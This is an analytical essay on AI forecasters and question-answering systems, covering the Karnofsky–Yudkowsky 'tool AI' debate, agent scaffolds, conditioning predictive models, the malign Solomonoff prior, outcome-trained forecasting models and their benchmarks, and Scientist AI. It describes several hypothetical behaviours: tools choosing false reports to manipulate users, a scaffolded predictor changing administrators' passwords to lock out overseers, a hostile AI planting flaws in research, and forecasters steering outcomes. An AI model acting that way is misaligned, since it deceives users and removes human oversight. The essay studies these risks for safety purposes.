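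*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that a decision maker who chooses at random must sometimes take an action with a worse forecast. The loss is small for this company, since picking solar 1% of the time reduces its overall chance of a profit by less than a tenth of a percentage point. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that a random choice can come close to always taking the best action, and that forecasters need only trust that every action remains possible.

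But the scores vary more when the random choice is rarer. In the example, the honest expert gains or loses about 67 points when the company picks solar and gets nothing when it picks wind. A learning system would need many such decisions before the average score became clear, and few companies make large investments that often.

Giving every action some chance of being chosen is unacceptable when one of them could be a disaster. A government that wanted honest forecasts about a plan that might start a war would have to leave some chance of carrying it out. It could rule the plan out, but then nobody could score forecasts about it, and officials would have to judge without that check which plans are too dangerous to try. Decision makers may also find it hard to keep a promise to choose at random. After reading that one action will probably fail, they have good reason to take another, and a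 forecaster that predicts this can again gain by lying.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* avoids the random choice by asking experts to forecast something observable that stands in for the consequences of each action. For example, the energy company could ask how much sun and wind a site will get next year, which it can measure no matter what it builds. But it would have to work out for itself how much profit that sun and wind would produce, which is part of what it wanted the expert for.

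Chen and colleagues' other method asks a single expert which action to take and rewards the expert according to the outcome. If the expert's pay rises with the company's profit, the expert does best by recommending the action with the highest expected profit, and the company can follow the advice every time. The method works for a broad class of preferences, including those of anyone who maximises expected value.

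This brings back the problem of values for an AI adviser, because developers have to specify how good each outcome is to calculate the training reward. Anything they leave out, such as the farms' wells, doesn't affect the reward. Training on that reward also selects recommendations for their effects on the world, which pushes the adviser towards becoming an agent.

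## A tool that shows options and leaves the choice to people

Training an adviser on how its advice turns out pushes it towards becoming an agent. Karnofsky wanted powerful AI only to work out the options and show them with their likely results, leaving the choice to people. He argued for this in May 2012 in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, and *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the part about tools.

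### Google Maps as a model for powerful AI

Google Maps scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the map. Karnofsky pointed out that the software plans routes far better than he can, yet isn't trying to maximise any quantity in the world, so it has no reason to trick him. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each.

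On Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it, along with its likely effects and other actions that would score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software. He also suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before performing any of them.

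Karnofsky concluded that people could inspect the tool's reasoning and predictions without having to fear that it had arranged them to mislead. The tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary mistake. He also thought such a tool could help so much with designing Friendly AI that it would make all earlier work on the problem irrelevant. For example, people could use it to test a goal before they built an agent to pursue it.

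He also answered the worry that a system must act to gather data. His tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool reports this, along with how to get it, and people decide whether to go ahead. Once a kind of request had proved harmless many times, they could let the tool make it without approval.

### Plans that people can't check

In June, Yudkowsky (2012) answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that "show people a plan" sounds safe mainly because it is an English phrase and not yet a design. Karnofsky had sketched the design as a short program that tries every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it and reports the best. Google Maps can't try every possible route. A practical route planner follows the most promising roads first, and the faster versions of this method guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. With a factor of 1.5, the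 program may return a 90-minute route when the best takes an hour. A tool for open-ended problems would have no such guarantee. Its answer would depend on which plans its search generates most easily, as well as on what the user asked for.

Yudkowsky gave the Rubik's Cube as an example of a hard search. After the puzzle appeared, researchers took about thirty years to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. He argued that a tool able to outdo humanity on such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which would make it very different from a map.

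People would also struggle to understand its answers. The full explanation for a pawn move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Reading one continuation per second, you would need 32 years for the first billion. Or suppose the tool predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Yudkowsky noted that people can't work out for themselves whether the protein would fold as predicted.

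These examples show that people can't always inspect the reasoning, but in both cases they can still test the result, by playing out the chess game or making the protein in a laboratory. Testing helps much less with plans that are slow or irreversible, such as the adviser's plans for the town's water.

Even a plan that people can follow has more effects than anyone could read about, so the tool has to choose which ones to show. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky suggested that users could ask about the plan's effect on anything they liked. Yudkowsky responded with two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the tool has no information that music matters, it may describe the two plans identically, and Karnofsky's follow-up questions help only a user who thinks to ask about the music. A tool that lists every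 effect, down to the changes in its own files, will never finish. So the tool, like an adviser, needs information about human values to choose what to display, even though it recommends nothing.

Karnofsky replied that software developers had solved such problems many times. Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, but its route map shows the user what it predicts and roughly why. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought nobody could easily say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of finding out and had used them to improve it. Neither offered evidence about the Netflix team. In his own work, Yudkowsky expected that keeping parts of an AI understandable to its programmers might account for 30% of the total difficulty.

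### Choosing words for their effect

If the true reasons are too long to read, a developer might ask the tool for reports that people can understand. The tool could then predict what the user would believe after reading each possible explanation, and display the one with the best result. Yudkowsky warned that such a tool is an agent whose actions are explanations, because it chooses its words for their effect on a person.

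Suppose a fit, experienced hiker asks the tool how to cross a mountain. The ridge path is quicker but has a 10% chance of a storm, while the valley path has no chance of one. The hiker would take the ridge if told the plain facts. Now suppose the tool searches through everything it could say.

| What the tool's report must achieve | Report that does best | What the hiker does |
|---|---|---|
| The hiker's expectations match what happens | "You aren't fit enough for either path" | Stays at home, expects a dry day indoors and gets one |
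| The hiker crosses safely | "The ridge has a 50% chance of a storm" | Takes the valley |
| The hiker gives the tool a high rating | "The ridge has no chance of a storm" | Takes the ridge and usually comes back pleased |

All three reports are false. Even the aim in the top row, which seems the most innocent because it concerns only accurate expectations, rewards a false report. An honest report leaves the hiker on the ridge with an uncertain outcome and an expected quadratic loss of 0.09. The loss is zero if the hiker stays at home, so the tool scores better by removing the uncertainty, as the theatre forecaster did by announcing certain success.

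Yudkowsky quoted a grimmer example from a reader, Viliam_Bur. Someone asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the tool replies that they are certain to die soon. The person then commits suicide, so the prediction counts as accurate and the treatment cost is zero. Yudkowsky thought that somebody could find a way for each aim a developer wrote down to go wrong, though he didn't claim that any particular failure was bound to happen.

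Karnofsky's proposal left this step out. He specified that a fixed procedure with no utility function should print the plan and answer questions about it. For the hiker, the procedure would fill in a template with each path's length and chance of a storm, regardless of what the hiker might do next.

The user's reaction can also affect the tool earlier, while it is scoring plans. A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that his sketch didn't make clear whether the tool predicts what would happen if people carried out a plan or what would happen if the tool displayed it. If the aim is the hiker's safety, a tool that predicts the effects of displaying a plan might give "climb the icy north face" an excellent score, even though the climb would be very dangerous, because the hiker would read the plan and go home.

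Another reader suggested having the tool model the user as someone who always does what the plan says. The tool would then rate a plan no higher for tricking the user. If its aim were to make the user happy, it would openly tell the user to take drugs, and the user could refuse. But real people follow plans imperfectly. A glacier may be safe to cross at four in the morning and deadly by noon, and the tool would rate the crossing as safe because it assumes that the hiker gets up on time.

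### Which tools Yudkowsky's reply covers

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had described a few dangerous tools and then dismissed all tools. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that neither writes new programs nor manipulates drivers. Another saw a large gap between a tool powerful enough to be interesting and one that outperforms all of humanity. Automated theorem provers, for example, had already found results that people hadn't, without doing research as people do. A third asked how anyone knew that only a small share of tools were dangerous.

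The answer depends on which of Yudkowsky's arguments we consider. His argument about manipulation applies to tools that choose a plan or its wording for the effect on the reader. This includes a tool trained on users' ratings of its reports, because that training rewards wording that pleases people, even if the planning is honest. The argument doesn't apply to a tool that fills in a fixed template and scores each plan on the assumption that people will follow it.

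His argument about complexity applies more broadly, because a plan that nobody can understand or safely test may do harm even if the tool presents it honestly. This risk is small for a proof that a simple program can check, or for a choice between two familiar roads.

The two men's real disagreement was about tools whose plans make sense only after a skilled explanation. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could explain a superhuman plan, since people may explain things by predicting what a listener will understand. He called a planner whose thoughts people could read directly "not unthinkable" but hard to build. Karnofsky needed something of this kind, because he wanted a tool that could help design Friendly AI. The example of Google Maps gives little reason to think that a template could convey what such a tool had worked out.

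### Making an agent from a predictor

A tool with no goals can still be part of a system that has one. In emails from May and June 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed how easily this could happen. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype, warned that somebody only had to connect the tool to "a trivial 'master' program". Developers now call such a program a scaffold: ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs. It could work like this:

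1. The scaffold stores a goal and a list of actions it is able to take.
2. It asks the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the goal.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to the data and starts again.

The scaffold picks the action a that maximises P(G | a, D), where G is the goal and D is the data so far. The predictor supplies this probability for each action, and choosing the largest takes a single line of code.

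Suppose the goal is to keep a website running for a month. The predictor gives a 90% chance of success if nothing changes and 97% if the scaffold rents a spare server. If the scaffold changes the administrators' passwords so that nobody can switch the site off, the chance is 99%. All three forecasts are correct. A person who saw the list would rent the server, but the scaffold changes the passwords because that option has the highest chance of success.

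The predictor has no goals for the website, and the scaffold contains no information about what a password is. Yet together they have locked people out, for the same instrumental reason that a power-seeking agent would. A scaffold can also block dangerous actions, which is how the developers of Scientist AI want to use one.

Tallinn's example was a master program that repeatedly queries the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that turning his tool into an agent this way was probably easy, though he noted that a program limited to sending data might achieve less than a well-funded person. But he didn't expect people to do it. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to the controls of a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", and he thought people would let software act only once they were very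 confident that it was safe. He worried more about a greedy user who asked the tool how to build superweapons and then followed the instructions.

How much safety the person adds depends on how often they would reject the highest-scoring action for good reasons. Someone who approves every suggestion only delays the action. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried, without getting very far, to say precisely what people gain by having a human approve an AI's suggestions.

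The loop is evidence for only one of three claims that people make against tools, and each claim calls for a different response.

| Claim | When it is true | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has goals | Something inside it picks plans or words for their effect on the reader | A fixed display, and plans that the tool scores as if people will follow them |
| The tool and its user together act like an agent | A person or a scaffold carries out the suggestions without judging them | Control over who uses the tool and what they connect to it |
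| An agent will replace the tool | Agents do the same work faster, better or more cheaply | Rules or agreements that bind competing developers |

A developer could build a tool that is perfectly free of goals and still lose its customers to a rival who sells agents.

### Why developers turn tools into agents

Karnofsky believed that most software already worked as a tool and that powerful AI therefore would too. Yudkowsky thought this was true only of the software that people notice. A computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. In most cases, he argued, consulting a person takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

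Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology, developed the economic argument in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The pressure he describes to turn tools into agents comes from developers and their customers, not from the AIs themselves. He argues that agents are better than tools both at getting things done and at learning and reasoning.

Letting the machine act without human approval mainly saves time. In a programming job of 100 steps, the machine might need 10 seconds for each step and a person 50 seconds to read and approve it, so the job takes 100 minutes. If the developer makes the machine ten times faster, the job still takes 85 minutes, because most of the time is spent on human review. Without the review, the faster machine finishes in under two minutes. As the machine gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. Tallinn predicted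 in 2011 that competing groups would be under pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people.

Gwern also makes the less obvious point that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to collect, how long to think about a problem, and when to look something up or run another program. Choosing the data can greatly reduce how much of it the system needs. Suppose an engineer wants to know at which whole number of kilograms, from 1 to 1,000, a certain type of beam breaks. A system that picks each test load itself can halve the remaining range every time and finish in 10 tests. A system that receives results for randomly drawn loads needs about 1,500 on average, because the draws must include both the heaviest load the beam holds and the lightest one that breaks it.

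Karnofsky's tool could keep nearly all of this advantage. It would propose each load, and the engineer would approve ten requests in total. Approval becomes impractical when a system makes thousands of small decisions a minute about what to calculate next. But many of those decisions affect only its own computation, and a developer can cap the total computing power without approving each one. Gwern's argument about learning is therefore strongest for work that requires fast, frequent trials in the world, such as trading or repairing software, and weaker for questions that a fixed body of data can answer.

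Karnofsky had heard a version of the economic argument before he published. He answered that a programmer who released an agent to win a race would be ignoring common sense about safety out of greed, and would ignore any theory of Friendly AI too. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, whose research programme he was criticising. It also implies that a safe tool doesn't protect anyone from somebody else's agent.

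### Tools and agents in 2026

Developers now sell their leading systems as agents that can run programs, search the web and change files. This fits what Gwern and Tallinn wrote about incentives and counts against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would remain the normal form of AI. It doesn't show whether developers became very confident that their agents were safe before selling them, as he thought they would.

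People who looked back at the dispute in 2023 drew different lessons. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI systems had become far more general than supporters of tools expected, yet hardly behaved like agents. This surprised the writer, who would have expected such general ability to require agency. Another thought development was heading towards agents by default, and that developers would have to coordinate to avoid building them.

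The second view better predicted what developers would sell, but the first matters more for pure question-answerers because it suggests that a system can become very capable before anybody gives it the means to act. The move to agents doesn't test Karnofsky's claim that a system without an instruction to act has no motive to deceive. It also doesn't show whether customers need agents or merely find them convenient. A fair comparison would give the same model the same tasks twice, once with direct access to other computers and once with people carrying out its suggestions. It would measure how much work got done each way, and how often the version without access tried to talk people into something they would otherwise have refused.

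## Language models asked to forecast

Muehlhauser and Karnofsky wrote about systems that nobody had built. People now ask language models about the future every day. These models are unusual predictors because developers first train them to predict text rather than events.

In this first stage, called pretraining, the developer takes a huge collection of documents and adjusts the model until it is good at predicting each next word from the words before it. A model with no further training continues documents rather than answering questions. If you type "In 2030, the unemployment rate was", it produces a plausible continuation of a document containing those words. That document might be a government report, an economist's guess or a science fiction story.

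### What a document from 2030 would say

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare pretraining to predicting what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data, in which somebody writes about an event, a website publishes the text, and the developer collects it. To predict the pictures well, a model needs some grasp of what is in front of the camera, so Hubinger and colleagues think large language models must model the world and not just individual authors.

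A language model asked to forecast still predicts the text of a document, which may not match the facts. Suppose a bank is insolvent and its managers would hide this in their annual report. If a model continues the report accurately, its text will conceal the insolvency too.

A language model predicts how a document would continue, given that it starts with the prompt. Users can condition this prediction only on text, not directly on facts. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims people intend. The model wrote that no single solution exists, which is probably what a real document with that title would say. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from a research group called ARC, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution,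 although the model had not solved the problem.

A date in a prompt is ambiguous too. A report headed "2030" could come from 2030, or it could have been written earlier and set in the future. All the model's training documents date from before its training ended, which favours the second reading. Hubinger and colleagues found weak signs of this in GPT-3.5. It tended to use "today" for the present even when the prompt gave a future date. It also often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The pattern was uneven, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100.

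Developers could deal with this by training on documents in date order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. They could also label each training document with its date and web address, which would let a user ask for a particular website as it would appear on a future date.

### When the likeliest author is another AI

If these methods work, the model will predict documents from 2030, many of which AI systems will probably have written. When GPT-3.5 wrote a short essay on the future of AI for Hubinger and colleagues, it ended by naming "an AI writer" as the author, though OpenAI had already given the model further training, which may have affected the result. As AI improves, an impressive document becomes stronger evidence of an AI author. In 1990, human masters played the exceptionally strong games of chess, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer.

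A language model with no aims of its own can still be dangerous if it predicts text whose author has hostile aims. For example, an AI that wanted to manipulate people could publish a research paper that looks brilliant but contains a subtle flaw that serves its purposes. A model that predicted this paper accurately would reproduce the flaw.

How likely this is depends on what the user asks for. Suppose the model gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that a hostile AI is at work, and suppose such an AI would certainly produce the requested document. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the hostile AI wrote it.

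| Chance that people would write such a document | Chance that a hostile AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

Economists will certainly publish something about unemployment in 2030, so an ordinary forecast is even safer than the top row. A request for a complete cure for cancer by next spring belongs near the bottom. The figures also depend heavily on the assumption that a hostile AI would supply the document. If only one in a hundred hostile AIs would do so, the last figure falls from 91% to 9%. Hubinger and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a superintelligence could anticipate what people will ask for and arrange the world to match.

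Most of the proposed remedies are meant to make the model more likely to predict text written by a human. A user can ask about the near future, or split a large problem into parts that people could plausibly solve separately. The prompt can also describe a world in which something has slowed AI down, such as the destruction of chip factories or a nuclear war that some researchers survive. But an unusual condition makes the document itself less likely, and no condition about the future lowers the chance that a hostile AI already exists. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

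The simplest remedy is to ask the model for less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues expect careful conditioning to fail for anything beyond what people could conceivably produce, but they consider it the safest known way to use such models up to and slightly above the human level.

A model less capable than the AI it imitates can only guess what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a model could still be dangerous, just as you shouldn't take advice from a person who is trying hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. I think a clumsy imitation should be easier to detect than the original.

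The hazard also depends on the kind of answer. Readers in 2030 will be able to look up the previous year's unemployment rate, so even a hostile author has reason to report it correctly. A flaw in a long plan or research paper is much more likely to go unnoticed.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

Christiano has described a stranger version of this worry. It concerns Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that gives more weight to shorter programs. In this version, the hostile author lives inside one of the predictor's own hypotheses. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's account of the argument, describes roughly these steps:

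1. Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws. Solomonoff induction sets no limit on running time, so intelligent beings may evolve in one of them.
2. The beings work out that a short program could produce their universe, and that predictors in other universes give weight to such programs.
3. They simulate our world and find a predictor that people rely on for an important decision.
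4. They control a part of their universe that a program could easily read out, and make it match the data our predictor receives. The program that reads it out therefore predicts well and keeps its weight.
5. When the important question comes, they change the output to suit themselves.

Xu estimates that such a universe might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so if the beings' program and the best honest one differ by ten bits, the shorter gets about a thousand times the weight of the longer. The argument depends on how the two lengths compare, and nobody knows how to work that out.

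One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then starts to lie must be longer than one that always predicts honestly. Xu answers that the program contains only the laws of a universe, and that the beings who live there develop the plan to deceive, so the lie adds nothing to the program's length.

Others doubt that the beings would simulate other worlds, since this uses resources they could spend on things they value. Beings with opposite aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that one very simple universe could outweigh the rest on a given decision, or that each group could act only occasionally and take a share of the influence.

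Critics also object that the beings can't know which part of their universe the program reads, so most of their effort would be wasted. Defenders say the beings could write the same message in many places. They add that a program that picks out one ordinary camera on Earth isn't simple either.

The argument is weaker for language models, which do too little calculation per word to simulate a universe. But *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the details of Solomonoff induction aren't essential, and Hubinger and colleagues describe a version for trained models. If a model gives weight to the possibility that somebody is simulating its training data, a future AI could run many such simulations to influence what the model predicts.

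Considering that possibility doesn't improve a model's training score, so the model may well not learn to do it. A model that searched very broadly for explanations would consider it anyway, and Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a prompt could rule it out, because a simulation could contain any prompt. For now this concern is theoretical, and for a forecast of next month's oil price it is much less pressing than ordinary forecasting errors.

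### Training on approval and on outcomes

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to act as a helpful assistant, by asking people which answers they prefer and rewarding answers of that kind. Hubinger and colleagues thought this training might only fix a condition, so that the model predicts what a helpful assistant would write. It might instead turn the model into something other than a predictor, in which case their advice about conditions wouldn't apply. They were unsure when each description fits.

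Approval is also a poor guide to good forecasting. People who rate a forecast before the event can judge only whether it sounds convincing.

Researchers have therefore begun to train models on the outcomes of real events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B only information from before each event, had it state a probability, and used a proper scoring rule to reward it once they knew the outcome. Training improved the model's Brier score (the average quadratic loss, so lower is better) by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also outperformed a related model about seven times its size.

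Newer systems also learn to find their own evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to search for information, reason about it and give probabilities on several dates before each event, and they scored each forecast against the outcome. The Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Ye and colleagues attribute the gains to better searching and better probabilities.

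In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Filters hid anything published after each question's cutoff date. Training cut the model's searches per attempt from 3.8 to 2.25 and improved its calibration by 30–40%. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That gap is too small to show which is better, but the small model cost about 5% as much to run.

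Outcome training scores a model's forecasts against what happens. The score gives no credit for matching what an author in 2030 would write, which reduces the risk of the model imitating a hostile AI, at least in the final number. The reasoning before that number is still generated text, and the score affects it only indirectly. Developers also can't score a forecast for 2030 until 2030, so they have to hope that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Scientist AI, by contrast, is meant to treat documents as evidence about the world from the start.

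Too much of this training can make the forecasts worse. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%, which it treats as a sign that they have stopped searching and reasoning properly. It suggests stopping the training early.

These projects use reinforcement learning, which rewarded exaggeration in the theatre example, but their questions are already settled, so a forecast can't influence the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) is closer to the risky case because it asks about events that haven't happened yet. It generates about 2,000 questions a day and, once the outcomes are known, trains models on how their own predictions turned out. Three open-source models improved over successive days of training.

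If nobody acts on those predictions, they are as harmless as the hidden answers of a counterfactual oracle. But if a company trained a model this way on forecasts that it also sold to traders, the training could reward the model for steering the outcomes it forecasts.

The new forecasters also decide what to search for. Yudkowsky expected that decisions like this about gathering data would turn a question-answerer into an agent. A web search changes very little in the world, but the safety of such a system now depends partly on what its search tool allows it to do.

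### How well models forecast now

People have more reason to act on a forecast if the forecaster has a good record, and AI forecasters now have one. Three recent comparisons of AI forecasters with people differ considerably in design.

ForecastBench tests how well AI systems estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from databases of things like share prices. The benchmark compares the AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the latest results in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

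The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between AI systems and its professional forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the professionals by mid-2027. An AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup, which anyone can enter, for the first time on 5 September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

| Comparison | Design | Result |
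|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | AI systems on live questions, against superforecasters who last took part in 2024 | The best system, from Cassi AI, is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41) |
| Metaculus tournament, January to April 2026 | Teams of 10 bots and 10 professionals on the same 99 questions | Professionals ahead by 1.25 points per question (95% interval: 4.87 ahead to 2.37 behind) |
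| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Hundreds of entrants over four months, with more points for being closest for longest | AIs came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth |

The p-value of 0.41 in the ForecastBench result means that if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The test therefore didn't detect a difference, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good, because a larger test might detect one.

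The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the superforecasters' results date from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that its statistical adjustment grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

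On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first AI system to do so. The Institute considers these questions a better test of judgment because the database questions favour a system that can look up many figures. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, disputes how much these rankings show. In Dominus's analysis, 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on market questions than the market price supplied with each question, and none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. If that is right, a system could rank near the top by copying the price.

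The Metaculus tournament is a cleaner comparison, since people and bots answered the same questions in the same months. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's. A score of −1.25 means the bots' probability was typically about 1% lower than the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025 the score was −20.03, or about 18% lower. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

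Jeffrey Liang won the cup with a bot that he built in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and four months is too short to test forecasts about the next few years. A few weeks earlier, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had compared such tournament successes to "exhibition results".

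Conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under different policies, are harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The coastal town would need conditional forecasts to choose its own water plan, so a win in the Metaculus Cup is weak evidence that the town could rely on these forecasts.

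None of the three comparisons measures how a system handles events that depend on its own forecast. In the spring tournament, the bots' forecasts stayed hidden and bots had only 90 minutes to answer each question, so they had little opportunity to influence anything. This design is good for measuring accuracy, but it leaves out the cases that worried Muehlhauser.

### What forecasts and arguments do to readers

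AI forecasts are cheap enough to consult often. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of its competitor Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasts are probably already having a small impact on markets, because some customers use them to trade. He gives no measurement of that impact, and his company sells AI forecasts.

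Controlled experiments provide better evidence that forecasts change behaviour. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) found that election forecasts given as win probabilities made people more certain of the result and confused many of them. A candidate whom the polls put at 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, has about an 84% chance of winning, which makes the same race sound nearly settled. Win probabilities also reduced voting in a game in which participants had to pay to vote. We can't infer from a game with small payments how many people would stay at home in a real election, but the experiment shows that the form of an accurate forecast can affect what people do.

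A system that can write at length has more ways to influence people. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This is evidence that a model can persuade people on request, but it may have no tendency to steer them when they ask for a forecast. If steering does occur, though, the ability to persuade makes it more worrying. Hubinger and colleagues note that people might refuse to carry out a plan if the forecast for it looked terrible. A system that selected forecasts for predictability would then have to find futures that were predictable and also looked good to readers, who are poor judges of distant futures. A persuasive system would be better at making those futures look good.

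To test whether a model steers, a researcher could ask it for the same forecast twice, saying once that nobody will read it before the event and once that the public will. Different answers wouldn't be enough to show steering, because publication can change the true probability. The researcher could therefore use a case where the effect of publication is known, such as the theatre's roof appeal, which has a 50% chance of success without a published forecast and a chance of 30% plus half the forecast with one. If the researcher gives the model these facts and promises to score it by the quadratic rule, its answers should show which rule it uses to choose a forecast.

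| How the model settles on a forecast | If nobody reads it | If donors read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the donors' reaction | 50% | 50% |
| Allows for the reaction and reports honestly | 50% | 60% |
| Picks the forecast with the best expected score | 50% | 100% |

The training studies and tournaments described here had other purposes, and none reports such a comparison. The comparison would be most informative if run on the same forecaster before and after reinforcement learning on forecasts that people had read, because that training is the most likely to move a model from the second row to the third.

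## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no stake in outcomes

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks that training a language model to imitate human text or win human approval can give it goals that nobody intended. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a predictor without such goals. Bengio and colleagues described this predictor, Scientist AI, without equations in February 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) gave an overview of a revised design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then argued mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous version.

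Fornasiere and colleagues break agency into three parts: intelligence, the means to act, and a preference for some outcomes over others. They want Scientist AI to be as intelligent as possible, with few means to act and no preferences. A system has a preference, in their sense, if it favours one of two outcomes that are otherwise equal. A program that labels photographs has no preference if its training follows from the data alone, but it has one if its designers count every cat photograph twice during training.

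### Recording text as claims

Scientist AI is meant to avoid repeating false claims through "contextualization", which turns each document into a record of who stated what, where and when. If the managers of an insolvent bank write in their 2029 annual report that "the bank is sound", the sentence becomes "the managers stated in their 2029 report that the bank is sound", which is true. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

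Suppose 20% of the banks in a troubled region are insolvent. Sound banks always report that they are sound, and insolvent banks report the same 95% of the time. A model that continues annual reports will write "sound" 99% of the time. Scientist AI should also answer 99% if someone asks how likely a bank is to report that it is sound. But if someone asks for the probability that a bank calling itself sound is insolvent, it should answer about 19%.

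To learn about facts that nobody measured, the system looks for explanations. Whenever a record contains a claim, a component called the Explainer must propose "this claim is true" as one possible reason why somebody made it. The predictor then gives that reason a probability. If chemists in ten countries report that a compound is toxic, its toxicity explains all ten reports more simply than a separate reason for each chemist would. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect facts to get a higher probability than other explanations in most cases, though they treat this as an assumption that researchers should test. The assumption seems weakest where many sources share the same motive or the same mistake. If a thousand articles copy one misleading press release, the system has to find that common explanation, which is simple and doesn't require the claim to be true.

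One objection is that nearly all the training data outside mathematics and science would consist of claims, so the system might never learn what a question about the facts means in other fields. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's rule gives the predictor practice with such questions in every field where people make claims. Another objection concerns moral statements. The system can record that somebody called torture wrong without settling whether moral claims can be true at all, and its developers don't promise that it will find the moral truth. It could predict which water plans a town's residents would object to, but the residents would still have to decide which objections matter.

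Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished method. Somebody still has to build software that can sort internet text into claims and facts with few mistakes.

### Training towards a fixed target

The predictor, written Q, takes a question y and a context x and returns a probability. Training pushes this towards

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

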